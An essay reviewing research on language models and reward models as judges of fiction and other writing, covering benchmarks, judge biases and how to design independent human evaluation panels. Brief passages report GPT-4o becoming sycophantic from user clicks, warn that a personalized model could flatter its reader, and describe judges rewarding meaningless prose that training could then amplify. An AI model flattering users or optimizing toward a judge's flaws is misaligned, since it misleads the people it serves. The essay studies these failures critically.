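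The critics and the judges may also have differed in how much chatbot prose they had read. Qureshi said that anybody who had used GPT-4o for more than five minutes would recognize the voice. On Alexander's theory, a judge who rarely reads such prose could honestly admire an effect that Qureshi was tired of. But most critics read the stories after hearing the accusation, which may have lowered their opinion of the stories. The Algorithmic Bridge cites, as a sign of AI, a line about a woman counting money "as if the numbers themselves had become slippery". A reader looking for evidence of a chatbot could easily miss that the simile has a definite meaning in a story about economic collapse, where the money really was losing its value.

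If the allegations are false, the prizes are not evidence of how juries judge AI writing. The disputes would show that confident readers can mistake a person's prose for a model's, and that the accused writer may then have to produce drafts and correspondence to keep a prize.

Even if the allegations are true, the cases can't show how strongly juries like AI writing. The Commonwealth panel chooses its winners collectively and doesn't publish separate scores, so the three disputed stories reflect one jury's decision. The number of AI-written stories among the 7,806 entries is also unknown. If models wrote half of the entries, a jury with no preference would choose at least three AI-written winners out of five about half the time. If models wrote a tenth, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so three AI-written winners would be good evidence that this jury preferred AI-written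 stories.

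## Language models as judges of writing

Expert readers are expensive, and they often disagree. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs. At that rate, having three writers rank each of 100,000 sets would cost $3 million. Developers who want that many judgements usually get them from a language model.

### Where a machine judge gets its taste

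A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given a text and instructions for judging it. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, had GPT-4o score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including character depth and speculative logic, and averaged the scores from three runs. To compare two stories, the judge usually explains its reasons and then names a winner. Many judges favor whichever story comes first, or whichever comes second, so careful researchers ask twice, swapping the order the second time.

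Using a language model as a judge requires no new preference data, but human preferences still affect the verdict. The model's developer has usually trained it on raters' choices, so it may have learned their tastes in prose. Whoever writes the judging instructions decides which qualities count. Researchers may also try several prompts and keep the one that best reproduces people's choices.

The alternative is a reward model, which is trained to match the preferences of whoever labeled its training pairs. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Either kind of judge may have learned from the same sort of raters as the model it is judging, so replacing people with a machine doesn't by itself create an independent standard.

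### Reddit upvotes as the answer key

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its choices with an answer key, and for fiction somebody has to decide what the right answers are. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to one another's prompts. In each pair of stories, the one with more upvotes counts as the right answer.

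The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal totals. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The more popular story was longer in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. When they skipped this step, a reward model learned to choose the longer story most of the time.

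The final dataset had 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge, choosing correctly 73 percent of the time. The best trained reward models reached 78 percent. Training a judge to write out its reasons first lowered its score to 72 percent.

Fein and colleagues tried six prompts and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes, not which was better. They acknowledge that upvotes also reflect humor, timing and an author's reputation. When they read 50 of the pairs themselves, they found the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline.

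They then tested their reward model on machine-written fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and chose the high-scoring one 56.4 percent of the time. If these crowdworkers agreed as little as the general readers who judged the MFA writers' imitations, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match a single reader's choice at most about two-thirds of the time. The result would then be less poor than it seems for a comparison of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories.

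### Annotators with a shared scoring guide

*LitBench* doesn't establish whether a judge is responding to good prose or to features that often accompany it. WritingPreferenceBench, the set of matched pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, is meant to remove those features as clues. But its pairs were only loosely matched for length, since the lengths of the winning English texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing ones.

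Language models wrote all the texts, which range from poems to product manuals. Eleven annotators scored them from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training, during which they discussed their disagreements over practice examples. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The answer key therefore reflects a taste that the annotators partly learned together. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of these pairs, so the taste of the same 11 people also helps decide which judges do well there.

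On the full set of 1,800 pairs, 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9 percent accuracy, hardly better than the 52.7 percent of standard reward models. The researchers call both results indistinguishable from chance, but accuracy varied widely between models. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, chose correctly in 68.7 percent of the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 chose correctly in 42.0 percent of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50 percent to be due to chance, so its preferences in Chinese prose were probably somewhat opposed to the annotators'.

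The average for standard reward models may also be slightly wrong. Two of the four models have the same English average and the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without the duplicate, the average would be 53.5 percent.

The result for reasoning reward models is less certain. The paper's abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8 percent, but that is the English score of one model, which scored 73.3 percent in Chinese. The other two reasoning models scored between 50.3 and 62.6 percent. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why one did so much better. Among prompted judges, those with special reasoning abilities had no consistent advantage.

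*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes that a model's accuracy can vary widely between genres. One reward model scored 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8 percent. But almost all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has only about 11 pairs and that those two models got two and nine of them right.

### Machine votes checked by people

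In StoryRMB, the test from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), judges must pick the best of four stories for the same prompt. Four other language models ranked the stories to create the answer key, and people then checked the result. When the models strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves.

GPT-4o was the best existing judge and scored 66.3 percent. The best existing trained reward model, ArmoRM, scored 49.7 percent. StoryReward, a new model trained on about 100,000 pairs, scored 75.0 percent.

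The answer key may favor prompted judges, because much of it started as judgments by similar models. GPT-4o also wrote one of the candidate stories for each prompt, so it sometimes judged its own work.

Existing judges did worse when the right answer was a human story and the other three came from models. Xia and colleagues conclude that these judges tend to prefer machine-written stories. StoryReward did better in these cases, but about 30,000 of its training pairs consisted of a human story and a version deliberately made worse using a model. It may therefore have learned to recognize human writing in addition to good storytelling.

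### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 pairs from five collections. Experts judged the pairs in four of them, including 144 pairs from *Art or Artifice?* (2023). The largest collection, with 1,959 pairs, uses votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Test | What counts as the right answer | Score by guessing | Best prompted judge | Best trained model |
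|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | More Reddit upvotes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Higher score from trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| StoryRMB | Models' ranking checked by people, or people's own | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Writing Quality | Experts' judgements in four sets, Arena votes in one | 50% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

Guessing earns only 25 percent on StoryRMB because there are four stories to choose from. Suppose a judge finds the three losing stories equally attractive and chooses as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A score of s on four stories then corresponds to a score on pairs of

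p = 3s / (1 + 2s)

GPT-4o's 66.3 percent converts to about 86 percent, and ArmoRM's 49.7 percent to about 75 percent. The conversion is rough because the losing stories weren't all alike, but a score just under half on StoryRMB is still well above chance.

The highest score a judge could achieve also differs between the tests. A judge can't predict upvotes that depended on when a story was posted, whereas WritingPreferenceBench removed the pairs on which its annotators were most divided. Nobody knows what score a perfect judge of literature would get on either test.

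Models that do well on one test can fail another. The best LitBench model scored between 47 and 67 percent on the five Writing Quality collections, and close to 50 on four of them. The reward model that leads the Writing Quality benchmark scored 24.0 percent on StoryRMB, about the same as guessing. That score may be partly due to length, since the model was trained on single paragraphs and StoryRMB uses stories. But the results also suggest that models learn different tastes from different labels, so 75 percent accuracy at judging fiction means little unless we know whose judgements the model was predicting.

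### Professional edits as a training signal

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted better evidence than a rater's choice between two drafts, because the preferred draft may still be bad. They used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 model-written paragraphs that trained writers then edited. Each edited paragraph counts as better than its draft, and both have a quality score from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained several reward models on 1,000 of these cases. The best one, built on ModernBERT-Large, learned to pick the edited version from a pair and to predict the score of a single paragraph. ModernBERT-Large is a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

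Its 74.3 percent on the Writing Quality benchmark is a plain average of five very different results.

| Collection | What the pairs compare | Edit-trained model | o3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Long texts, at least one by AI | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 67.5% |
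| Chatbot Arena | Two AI answers | 51.0% | 59.6% |

If every pair counted equally, the average would be 70 percent. Synthetic Mirror also seems to test whether a judge can recognize AI text, since the AI detector Pangram scored 100 percent on it without any training in literary quality. The LAMP test set comes from the same project as the training data. On the other three collections, o3, which had no training on edits, matched or beat the specialized model.

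This model scored 51.0 percent on Arena votes, which suggests that learning from professional edits hardly helped it predict visitors' choices. Trained and general readers had similarly disagreed about the MFA writers' imitations. But no judge in the study scored above 59.6 percent on these votes, so the votes may be hard to predict whatever standard a judge uses.

### A test on new paragraphs

The researchers then tried the edit-trained reward model on new texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained to imitate the professional edits, revised each draft 20 times. The reward model scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the original.

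Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text from 1 (best) to 3: the original draft, a random surviving revision and the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The model and the writers agreed on 66 percent of all comparisons, and on 72.2 percent of those where the two scores were more than a point apart.

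A judge that agrees with professional writers 66 percent of the time may not be far behind another professional, because the writers wouldn't have agreed perfectly with each other either. The trained readers of the imitations judged different texts, but their kappa of 0.41 corresponds to two readers making the same choice about 70 to 77 percent of the time.

The result doesn't show that the revisions would please experts in general. The reward model learned from paragraphs that MFA students had edited, and the nine judges were recruited through the mailing lists of leading MFA programs. A taste taught in those programs could have shaped both the reward model and the test. OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT labelers was similarly connected to the first.

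In a further experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. They used it to compare passages by 50 award-winning authors with language models' attempts at similar passages. The award-winning authors' median score was 8.9, and the models' medians ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With much more detailed prompts, the best models reached about 7, while MFA students working from the same details scored 8.6.

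The experiment is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that language models are far behind trained writers, though the conclusion may be right. The researchers had trained the reward model to give famous authors' paragraphs a 10, and the five authors it learned from were among the 50 in the comparison. Any feature that separates published human prose from AI text could have raised the human scores, whether or not it makes the prose better.

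### Judges that prefer machine prose

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* claims that language models prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. In the one example the paper prints, a model compares a passage by the French writer Annie Ernaux with its own version. In both, the narrator eats at a restaurant that treats her party with contempt. Ernaux describes the mirrors on the walls and some white, tasteless food. The model's narrator says that she has witnessed, in a pot of yogurt, "the precise moment when social class became visible to me".

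The model chose its own version, describing the narrator's realization as emotionally deep and criticizing Ernaux's descriptions as literal. The realization makes the passage's point obvious, which might lead someone reading quickly to agree, but the trained readers of the imitations had objected to exactly this kind of explanation. One example can't show how often models prefer their own writing to Ernaux's, let alone to other laureates'.

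In the benchmark's Synthetic Mirror comparisons, the right answer is to prefer the human text to the AI text. GPT-4o did so only 7.5 percent of the time. With five examples in the prompt, its score rose to 39.5 percent.

Other judges preferred the human text in the same pairs. OpenAI's o3 chose it 67.7 percent of the time, and Skywork, a standard reward model, chose it 90.3 percent of the time. A preference for machine prose is therefore common but not universal. It also depends on the texts, since another version of Skywork was among the judges that did worse with human stories on StoryRMB.

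A language model that judges writing might favor AI text in general or its own text in particular. To distinguish the two, researchers could have several models write and judge equally good stories, then check whether each model favors its own stories more than the other models do. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated 100 human and 100 GPT-3.5 texts in Persian on six qualities, including originality and fluency. Researchers can use these ratings for a simpler check of whether a model judges the GPT-3.5 texts more generously than people do.

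A judge's beliefs about the author can also affect its verdict. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, examines this attribution bias in both people and AI judges. In *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models*, a novelist describes giving Gemini 3 his own 450,000-word novel as if someone else had written it. The model graded it 87 out of 100. When he added a sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the grade fell to 35.

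He reports one run of each prompt, so we don't know how much the grade would vary between runs of the same prompt, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a 52-point difference. He says the model understood the book well and gave articulate reasons for both grades, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that the text determined the score.

### Nonsense with a high literary score

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models would notice when literary language stopped making sense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that he started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate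 the literary quality of each out of 10.

The models consistently rated nonsense higher. One highly rated passage includes "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found the effect in OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the latest at the time of his report in March 2026. It persisted when the models reasoned before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of the argument.

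The passage has the abstract nouns and striking images that nostalgebraist had found in fiction by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. A judge that rewards these features without checking whether they mean anything would score that style highly. Heilig's tests don't show where the models learned this, and he hadn't yet published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, accepted that such text can bypass a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. Heilig could test this by giving the same sentences to general and trained readers, along with some ordinary experimental poetry to see whether they can tell it from the nonsense.

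*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) reports a related weakness. Models rated sentences for profundity on a five-point scale and overrated statements such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity", which sounds deep but means nothing. Some versions of the prompt included an explanation that such sentences are not profound.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects OpenAI changed the model to recognize them. His published examples could also have entered its training data. In either case, researchers need new phrases to test whether a model has stopped praising nonsense or only recognizes his examples.

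### Putting the judge inside training

A judge's mistakes matter more when its scores are used as a reward in training. DeepSeek-R1 learned from another model's choices between answers, and in newer methods language models also write the scoring guide.

In *UniCreative* (2026), a critic model generates five criteria for judging the response to each writing request. Its instructions suggest plot structure, consistent characters and pacing for long fiction, and conciseness, uniqueness and emotional impact for poems. *Writer-R1* (2026) likewise starts with a scoring guide tailored to the request. A language model, prompted to act as a rigorous academic reviewer, scores each item in whole numbers and comments on strengths and possible improvements. These scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

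The process doesn't need a model answer or a rater for each new story, so it can cover requests for which nobody has collected preferences. Specific criteria also make a judge's decisions easier to inspect. If a story gets a low score for pacing, an editor can read the story and decide whether the score is fair.

But the judge still has to apply the criteria. Heilig's nonsense is unique, and a model could also give it high marks for emotional impact. Reinforcement learning on those scores would then make such phrases more common.

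Instructions meant to prevent bias can make a language model a worse judge of writing. The judging prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tells the model to ignore length, polished formatting and writing style unless the criteria mention them. This is sensible for answers about tax law, where elegant prose might hide a mistake, but a judge that followed the same rule for a short story would ignore much of what makes the story good.

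### What machine judges are good for

The obvious argument for machine judges is that they cost less than human readers. Fein and colleagues used one to rank 2,560 new stories and needed people to read only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A model can also read an entire novel before grading it, which the novelist who tested Gemini says few literary agents have time to do. He still thinks carefully used models are better than agents at identifying publishable work, though he offers no controlled comparison.

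Machine judges can also be more consistent than people, because researchers can fix the prompt and settings, and the model doesn't get tired. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Chiang and Lee in which models received the same instructions as human evaluators. The models' ratings tracked those of experts and stayed stable when the researchers changed the format of the prompt. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) cites another 2023 study, in which GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more than 80 percent of the time. That study covered general chatbot answers, so its figure is weak evidence about fiction.

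There is also direct evidence that a trained judge can improve the writing readers get. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. The better version of StoryReward picked a higher-ranked story than each of five other reward models in 68 to 75 percent of cases. The writers in the editing experiment also preferred the revisions that a reward model had selected.

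A developer can use the gap between two scores to decide when to rely on such a judge. When the edit-trained model's scores for two paragraphs differed by half a point or less, a professional writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55 percent of the time. When they differed by more than three points, the figure was 80 percent. A developer could therefore use the model to discard the clearly weaker drafts and pay writers to compare the close ones. The writers should also read some of the highest-scoring drafts, because even when the gap is wide, the judge may have given nonsense a high score.

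## What an independent evaluation would require

Researchers already pay professionals to judge model output in medicine and office work. Answers in these fields are more often simply right or wrong than in fiction, but qualified judges still disagree.

### Physicians' criteria for medical answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. Physicians wrote its criteria, and a reply gains or loses points on each one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers a single expectation, such as getting a fact right or telling someone when to seek care, and that the grader marks it as met or not met.

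The standard grader is GPT-4.1, a language model. To check it, OpenAI's researchers compared its marks with physicians' marks on 34 criteria that many conversations share. The physicians gave 60,896 marks, about two for each reply. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Guessing scores at most about 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the check and got 0.707. If the physicians disagreed with each other, no grader could score 1, because it couldn't match both.

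The check on the 34 shared criteria leaves out most of what the grader does. In the study of Google's summaries, 85 percent of the 41,180 criteria applied to only one conversation each, and GPT-4.1's performance on the shared criteria is weak evidence of how well it marks those.

The choice of grader also affects the results. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, replaced a grader fitted to physicians' marks with a stricter one based on GPT-5.1. Every model met fewer criteria, and some changed rank, although the two rankings stayed similar.

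A physician can list in advance what a safe reply about chest pain must contain, but a similar list for a short story is much harder to write without deciding most of what the story will be.

### Work compared by people in the same occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, had people compare finished work rather than apply fixed criteria. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

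On 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6 percent of the time. Its maker, Anthropic, is a rival of OpenAI, so the result is some reassurance that OpenAI's interest in the outcome didn't bias the evaluation.

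The judges agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, only 15 points more than if they had chosen at random between the model, the professional and a tie. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's is better, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. Chance probably also explains part of why agreement was highest for weak models. If judges favored the professional seven times in eight whatever the task, two of them would agree 78 percent of the time.

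An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human judges 66 percent of the time. It did worse on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human judges.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing in 2023, which applies written criteria to fiction. Researchers at Columbia University and Salesforce asked eight teachers, students and writers of fiction how they would measure creativity in a story. The researchers reduced the 126 suggestions to 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a meaning beneath its surface.

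Ten other experts, including two literary agents, then answered the questions about 48 stories. Each received $80 for reading four stories in a session of two hours or more. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The published stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, Claude's 30.0 percent, GPT-4's 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 percent. These models are long obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

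The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41. Their totals for each story correlated at 0.69, so they agreed more about how many tests a story passed than about which ones. Language models' answers to the same questions had almost no correlation with the experts' answers. The 2026 survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* points out that this result has to be read in light of the experts' moderate agreement, and describes the evidence on machine judges as mixed.

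Two choices probably helped the published stories. The eight people who proposed the criteria refined them while looking at a sample story from *The New Yorker*, and every human story in the test came from the same magazine. The models also tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their stories, up to 20 times, until the lengths matched, which is likely to make a short story worse.

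### Professional writers on a data company's platform

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* covers much newer models. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals compare pairs of texts, including stories, business documents and everyday messages, without knowing which models wrote them. One 2026 version of the ranking has Claude Fable 5 first with 1118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash second with 1075. Surge AI reports more than 5,000 comparisons but doesn't say how often its judges agree.

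Surge AI sells training data, which it advertises on the same page as the ranking, so it gains if developers conclude that they need professional judgements. Some of its judges may have helped train the models they rank. The company also chose them for their high scores over hundreds of tasks on its own platform. They may be excellent writers, but their earlier judgements also suited the company.

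One prompt in the ranking was for a story about what two neighbors leave unsaid while they look for a cat that may not exist. Claude Opus 4.5's story beat Gemini 3 Flash's. Both stories explain themselves at the end, the winner by saying that some things are "not meant to be found". The judge praised the winner's originality and subtle humor and didn't mention its ending, though the MFA writers who judged the imitations had often objected to endings that explain too much. One comparison can't show that Surge AI's judges have different standards from the MFA writers, but it is a reason to want a second panel.

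### Choosing the judges and hiding the authors

An independent test needs judges from outside the workforce that trains models. OpenAI's held-out labelers for InstructGPT would not qualify, because they came from the same vendors as the labelers who produced the training data. Organizers could recruit through magazines, publishers and translators' associations in several countries, and ask every candidate whether they have done paid work for AI companies.

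The organizers must also decide on the question and the analysis before they see any results, because people may change their criteria once they know the outcome, as several of the MFA writers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, measures and analysis for the experiment with 50 authors, and listed the small changes they made afterwards.

Evaluators can settle the question in advance without using a checklist. In Surge AI's example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon, a dull poem earns full marks if the criteria are only that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon. It may be better to ask judges which of two poems is better written and have them give reasons, as the MFA writers did.

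Judges who know who wrote a text may judge the author instead of the text, but hiding a model's name doesn't always conceal the source. In the GDPval comparisons, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* attributed more than 80 percent of the GPT stories to AI. Editing out such signs would change the prose being evaluated.

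Asking judges after each verdict to guess whether a person or a model wrote the story would show how often they identified the author correctly. It would not show whether prejudice affected their verdicts, since they might guess "AI" because a story is bad. To measure prejudice, the organizers could tell a random half of the judges that a person wrote a story and the rest that a model wrote it, then tell them all the truth afterwards. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would be the effect of what they were told about the author.

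### Planted texts

In Heilig's experiments, GPT models gave high literary ratings to nonsense. This suggests that a test should also include some texts whose relative quality the organizers already know, to check whether the judges can tell which are better.

Published fiction is one useful control. EQ-Bench Creative Writing is a popular ranking in which a language model scores stories against a list of criteria. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that leading models' stories scored 81 to 84 on it, while three collections of human stories, one of professional work from *The New Yorker* and two of amateur work, scored between 44 and 78.

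The researchers conclude that the criteria reward fluency, completeness and following instructions, but not narrative tension. If a ranking puts zero-effort model stories above edited magazine fiction, its organizers should at least check the criteria.

Organizers could also include a good story alongside a copy to which an editor has added clichés, and a passage that sounds literary but means nothing. Judges who prefer the damaged copy or admire the nonsense are responding to something other than the writing's quality. The same texts could test both human and machine judges.

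Any nonsense used in the evaluation has to be truly meaningless, because good judges can dismiss a difficult image too quickly. One of Surge AI's judges called a line by the model Kimi K2 nonsensical. In that line, the narrator says that time doesn't run straight but moves like a hound circling a tree. I think the line makes sense, and the hound returns in the story's last sentence. The judge's other complaint, that the first five sentences contain four metaphors, is much stronger. Organizers could avoid disputes about whether a passage is nonsense by taking one that makes sense and swapping its nouns at random.

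### Several whole stories, and a second reading

An evaluation needs more than one story from each model to detect repetition between stories. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that models reuse plot elements from one story to the next, while people rarely recreate each other's plots.

For fiction, each judge should grade a batch of stories by one model as well as individual stories, to catch details that the model repeats. A small batch is enough to reveal the most common ones. Lighthouses appeared in 51 percent of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected. At that rate, a judge who reads five stories has an 82 percent chance of finding lighthouses in at least two. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 percent, so a judge who reads ten stories has a 79 percent chance of seeing it in at least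 two. GDPval's organizers took three samples from each model for every task, but judges compared them one at a time.

The stories should be complete, unlike the 450-word imitations. In *Spoiler Alert*, models' stories became predictable well before they ended, while professional stories kept their tension for longer. Surge AI describes a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that readers can't notice in an excerpt that ends before the fall.

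Judges should also reread some stories after a few weeks. A twist may work only once, and a detail that seemed pointless may turn out to have prepared for the ending. Repeated verdicts also help separate taste from carelessness. If two editors disagree but each makes the same choice a month later, they probably have different tastes. If each reverses half of the earlier choices, we can learn very little from the original disagreement.

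### Reporting disagreement

The organizers should report results and agreement separately for each kind of judge. An average over everyone who judged the imitations would have depended mostly on how many general and trained readers the researchers hired. A combined kappa would have hidden how much less the general readers agreed with one another.

Different qualities may need separate scores too. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professionals from 13 countries judge AI-generated images, videos and web designs. The judges agreed more about whether a result followed the request than about whether it looked good. One judge thought an advertising image was "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

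In the last stage of work on advertising images, two models scored 4.00 and 4.03 out of 5 for following the request but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. A single average would hide that they differed only in appearance. Hopkins and colleagues argue that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't. This seems right, but low agreement can also come from careless ratings. The judges would have had to rate the same images twice to rule that out. The researchers are affiliated with Contra, the freelance network that supplied the judges.

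For stories, I would report at least three results separately: whether each story does what the request asked, how well written each kind of judge thinks it is, and how much stories by the same model repeat one another. A publisher and a parent who wants a bedtime story could then weigh the results differently.

### When the judges become raters

All of these precautions fail if a developer trains a model on the panel's verdicts. The judges then become raters, however distinguished they are, and the model can learn their habits as easily as it learned anyone else's. If a panel of editors reliably marks down stories that state their themes, a model trained on those marks may learn to end every story with someone looking silently out of a window. The editors' next scores would rise, at least until they tired of that ending.

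AI labs are already hiring such people. The Star's *AI companies are hiring writers to improve the tech's language and creativity* (2023) reported that Scale AI wanted creative writers, preferably with a master's degree or doctorate, for $25 to $50 an hour. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the screenwriter Robin Palmer describes spending 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through the recruiter Mercor. She looks at structure, characterization and clumsy transitions. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that some advertisements also ask for journalists and editors.

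This may well improve the models' writing, since Palmer can probably spot a weak scene that an ordinary rater would miss. But it also leaves fewer independent judges. If another screenwriter with the same training later praises the structure of a model's writing, that praise is weaker evidence than it would have been before Palmer and her colleagues started work.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whose judgement a model has learned from. CBS News reports that job advertisements seldom name the AI developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements, so a writer who joins an evaluation panel may be unable to say which models she has trained. The higher pay for AI training also makes it harder to recruit evaluators. Mercor says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average across all fields, while the experts in the Torrance test earned less than $40.

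A lasting test has to keep its judges' verdicts out of training. Developers also shouldn't use the verdicts to choose between versions of a model, as they could with Arena scores. The organizers could accept one version of each model per round, and only after its developer has committed to releasing it.

Secrecy makes a test harder to check, because outsiders need its data. *Art or Artifice?* released more than 2,000 expert assessments with explanations, Hopkins and colleagues published all their judges' responses, and OpenAI put GDPval's automatic grader online. These releases make the work easier to verify, but they also give developers something to train on. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method at the start and hold back the verdicts until a new panel and new requests have replaced the old ones.

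### A model for each reader

The opposing proposal is to fit the model to each reader instead of looking for better judges. On this view, replacing crowdworkers with editors only changes whose average taste the model learns. People like different books, and an inoffensive style may not delight any of them.

The low agreement among general readers supports this, since even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match a single reader's choice only about two-thirds of the time. A personal model could do better, but only if the reader's taste is steady. Suppose she makes the same choice 70 percent of the time when she sees a pair again, and all pairs are equally hard for her. She then picks the text she really prefers about 82 percent of the time, so a personal model could predict at most that share of her choices. If she repeats only 55 percent of her choices, the limit falls to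 66 percent, and a personal model would do almost no better than predicting the majority's choice. Researchers could measure how steady readers' tastes are by showing them the same pairs twice.

Personalization also needs a lot of data. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to teach GPT-2 a single style. One reader would need 83 hours to make that many at a minute each. A developer could ask for fewer comparisons by starting from a group of readers with similar tastes, or could infer preferences from past conversations, with some loss of privacy.

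I worry more about the kind of preference such a model would learn. OpenAI thought users' clicks had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and a model fitted to one person's clicks could flatter that person more skillfully. It might also keep a reader's taste from changing. Hume's reader loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, but a model that learned his taste at twenty might keep giving him Ovid.

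Personalization would still need evaluation. Readers could use a personal model and an ordinary one for a month each, without knowing which was which, and then say which they wanted to keep. This would show whether users prefer personalization, but a publisher could not use the results to decide which model writes better, because each reader would have judged a different personal model.

### An experiment with two copies of one model

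Nobody yet knows how much a model's fiction would change if trained writers replaced general readers as its raters. To test this, researchers could take an open base model and train it on human-written stories until it reliably wrote one when asked. The model would then write 5,000 pairs of stories of about 300 words each. General readers and trained writers would choose between the same pairs, with the same instructions and as much time as they wanted. The researchers would then train one copy of the model on the general readers' choices and another on the writers' choices.

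The groups should differ in taste but not in how clear a signal they provide. If raters agree as much as they did on the imitations, each pair would need 24 general readers for their majority vote to be about as reliable as that of three writers. The researchers would also stop training when both copies had reached the same KL divergence from the original. Otherwise one copy might seem better or worse only because it had changed more.

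Editors, critics and translators from several countries, none with an MFA or experience training models, would form a third panel to judge the results. For each of 200 requests, they would compare two complete stories of about 1,500 words, one from each copy, with planted texts mixed in. If the panel's majority really favored one copy in 60 percent of pairs, 200 pairs would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. With three judges per pair, the reading would take about 120 hours. Each judge would also grade the variety within a batch of ten stories from each copy.

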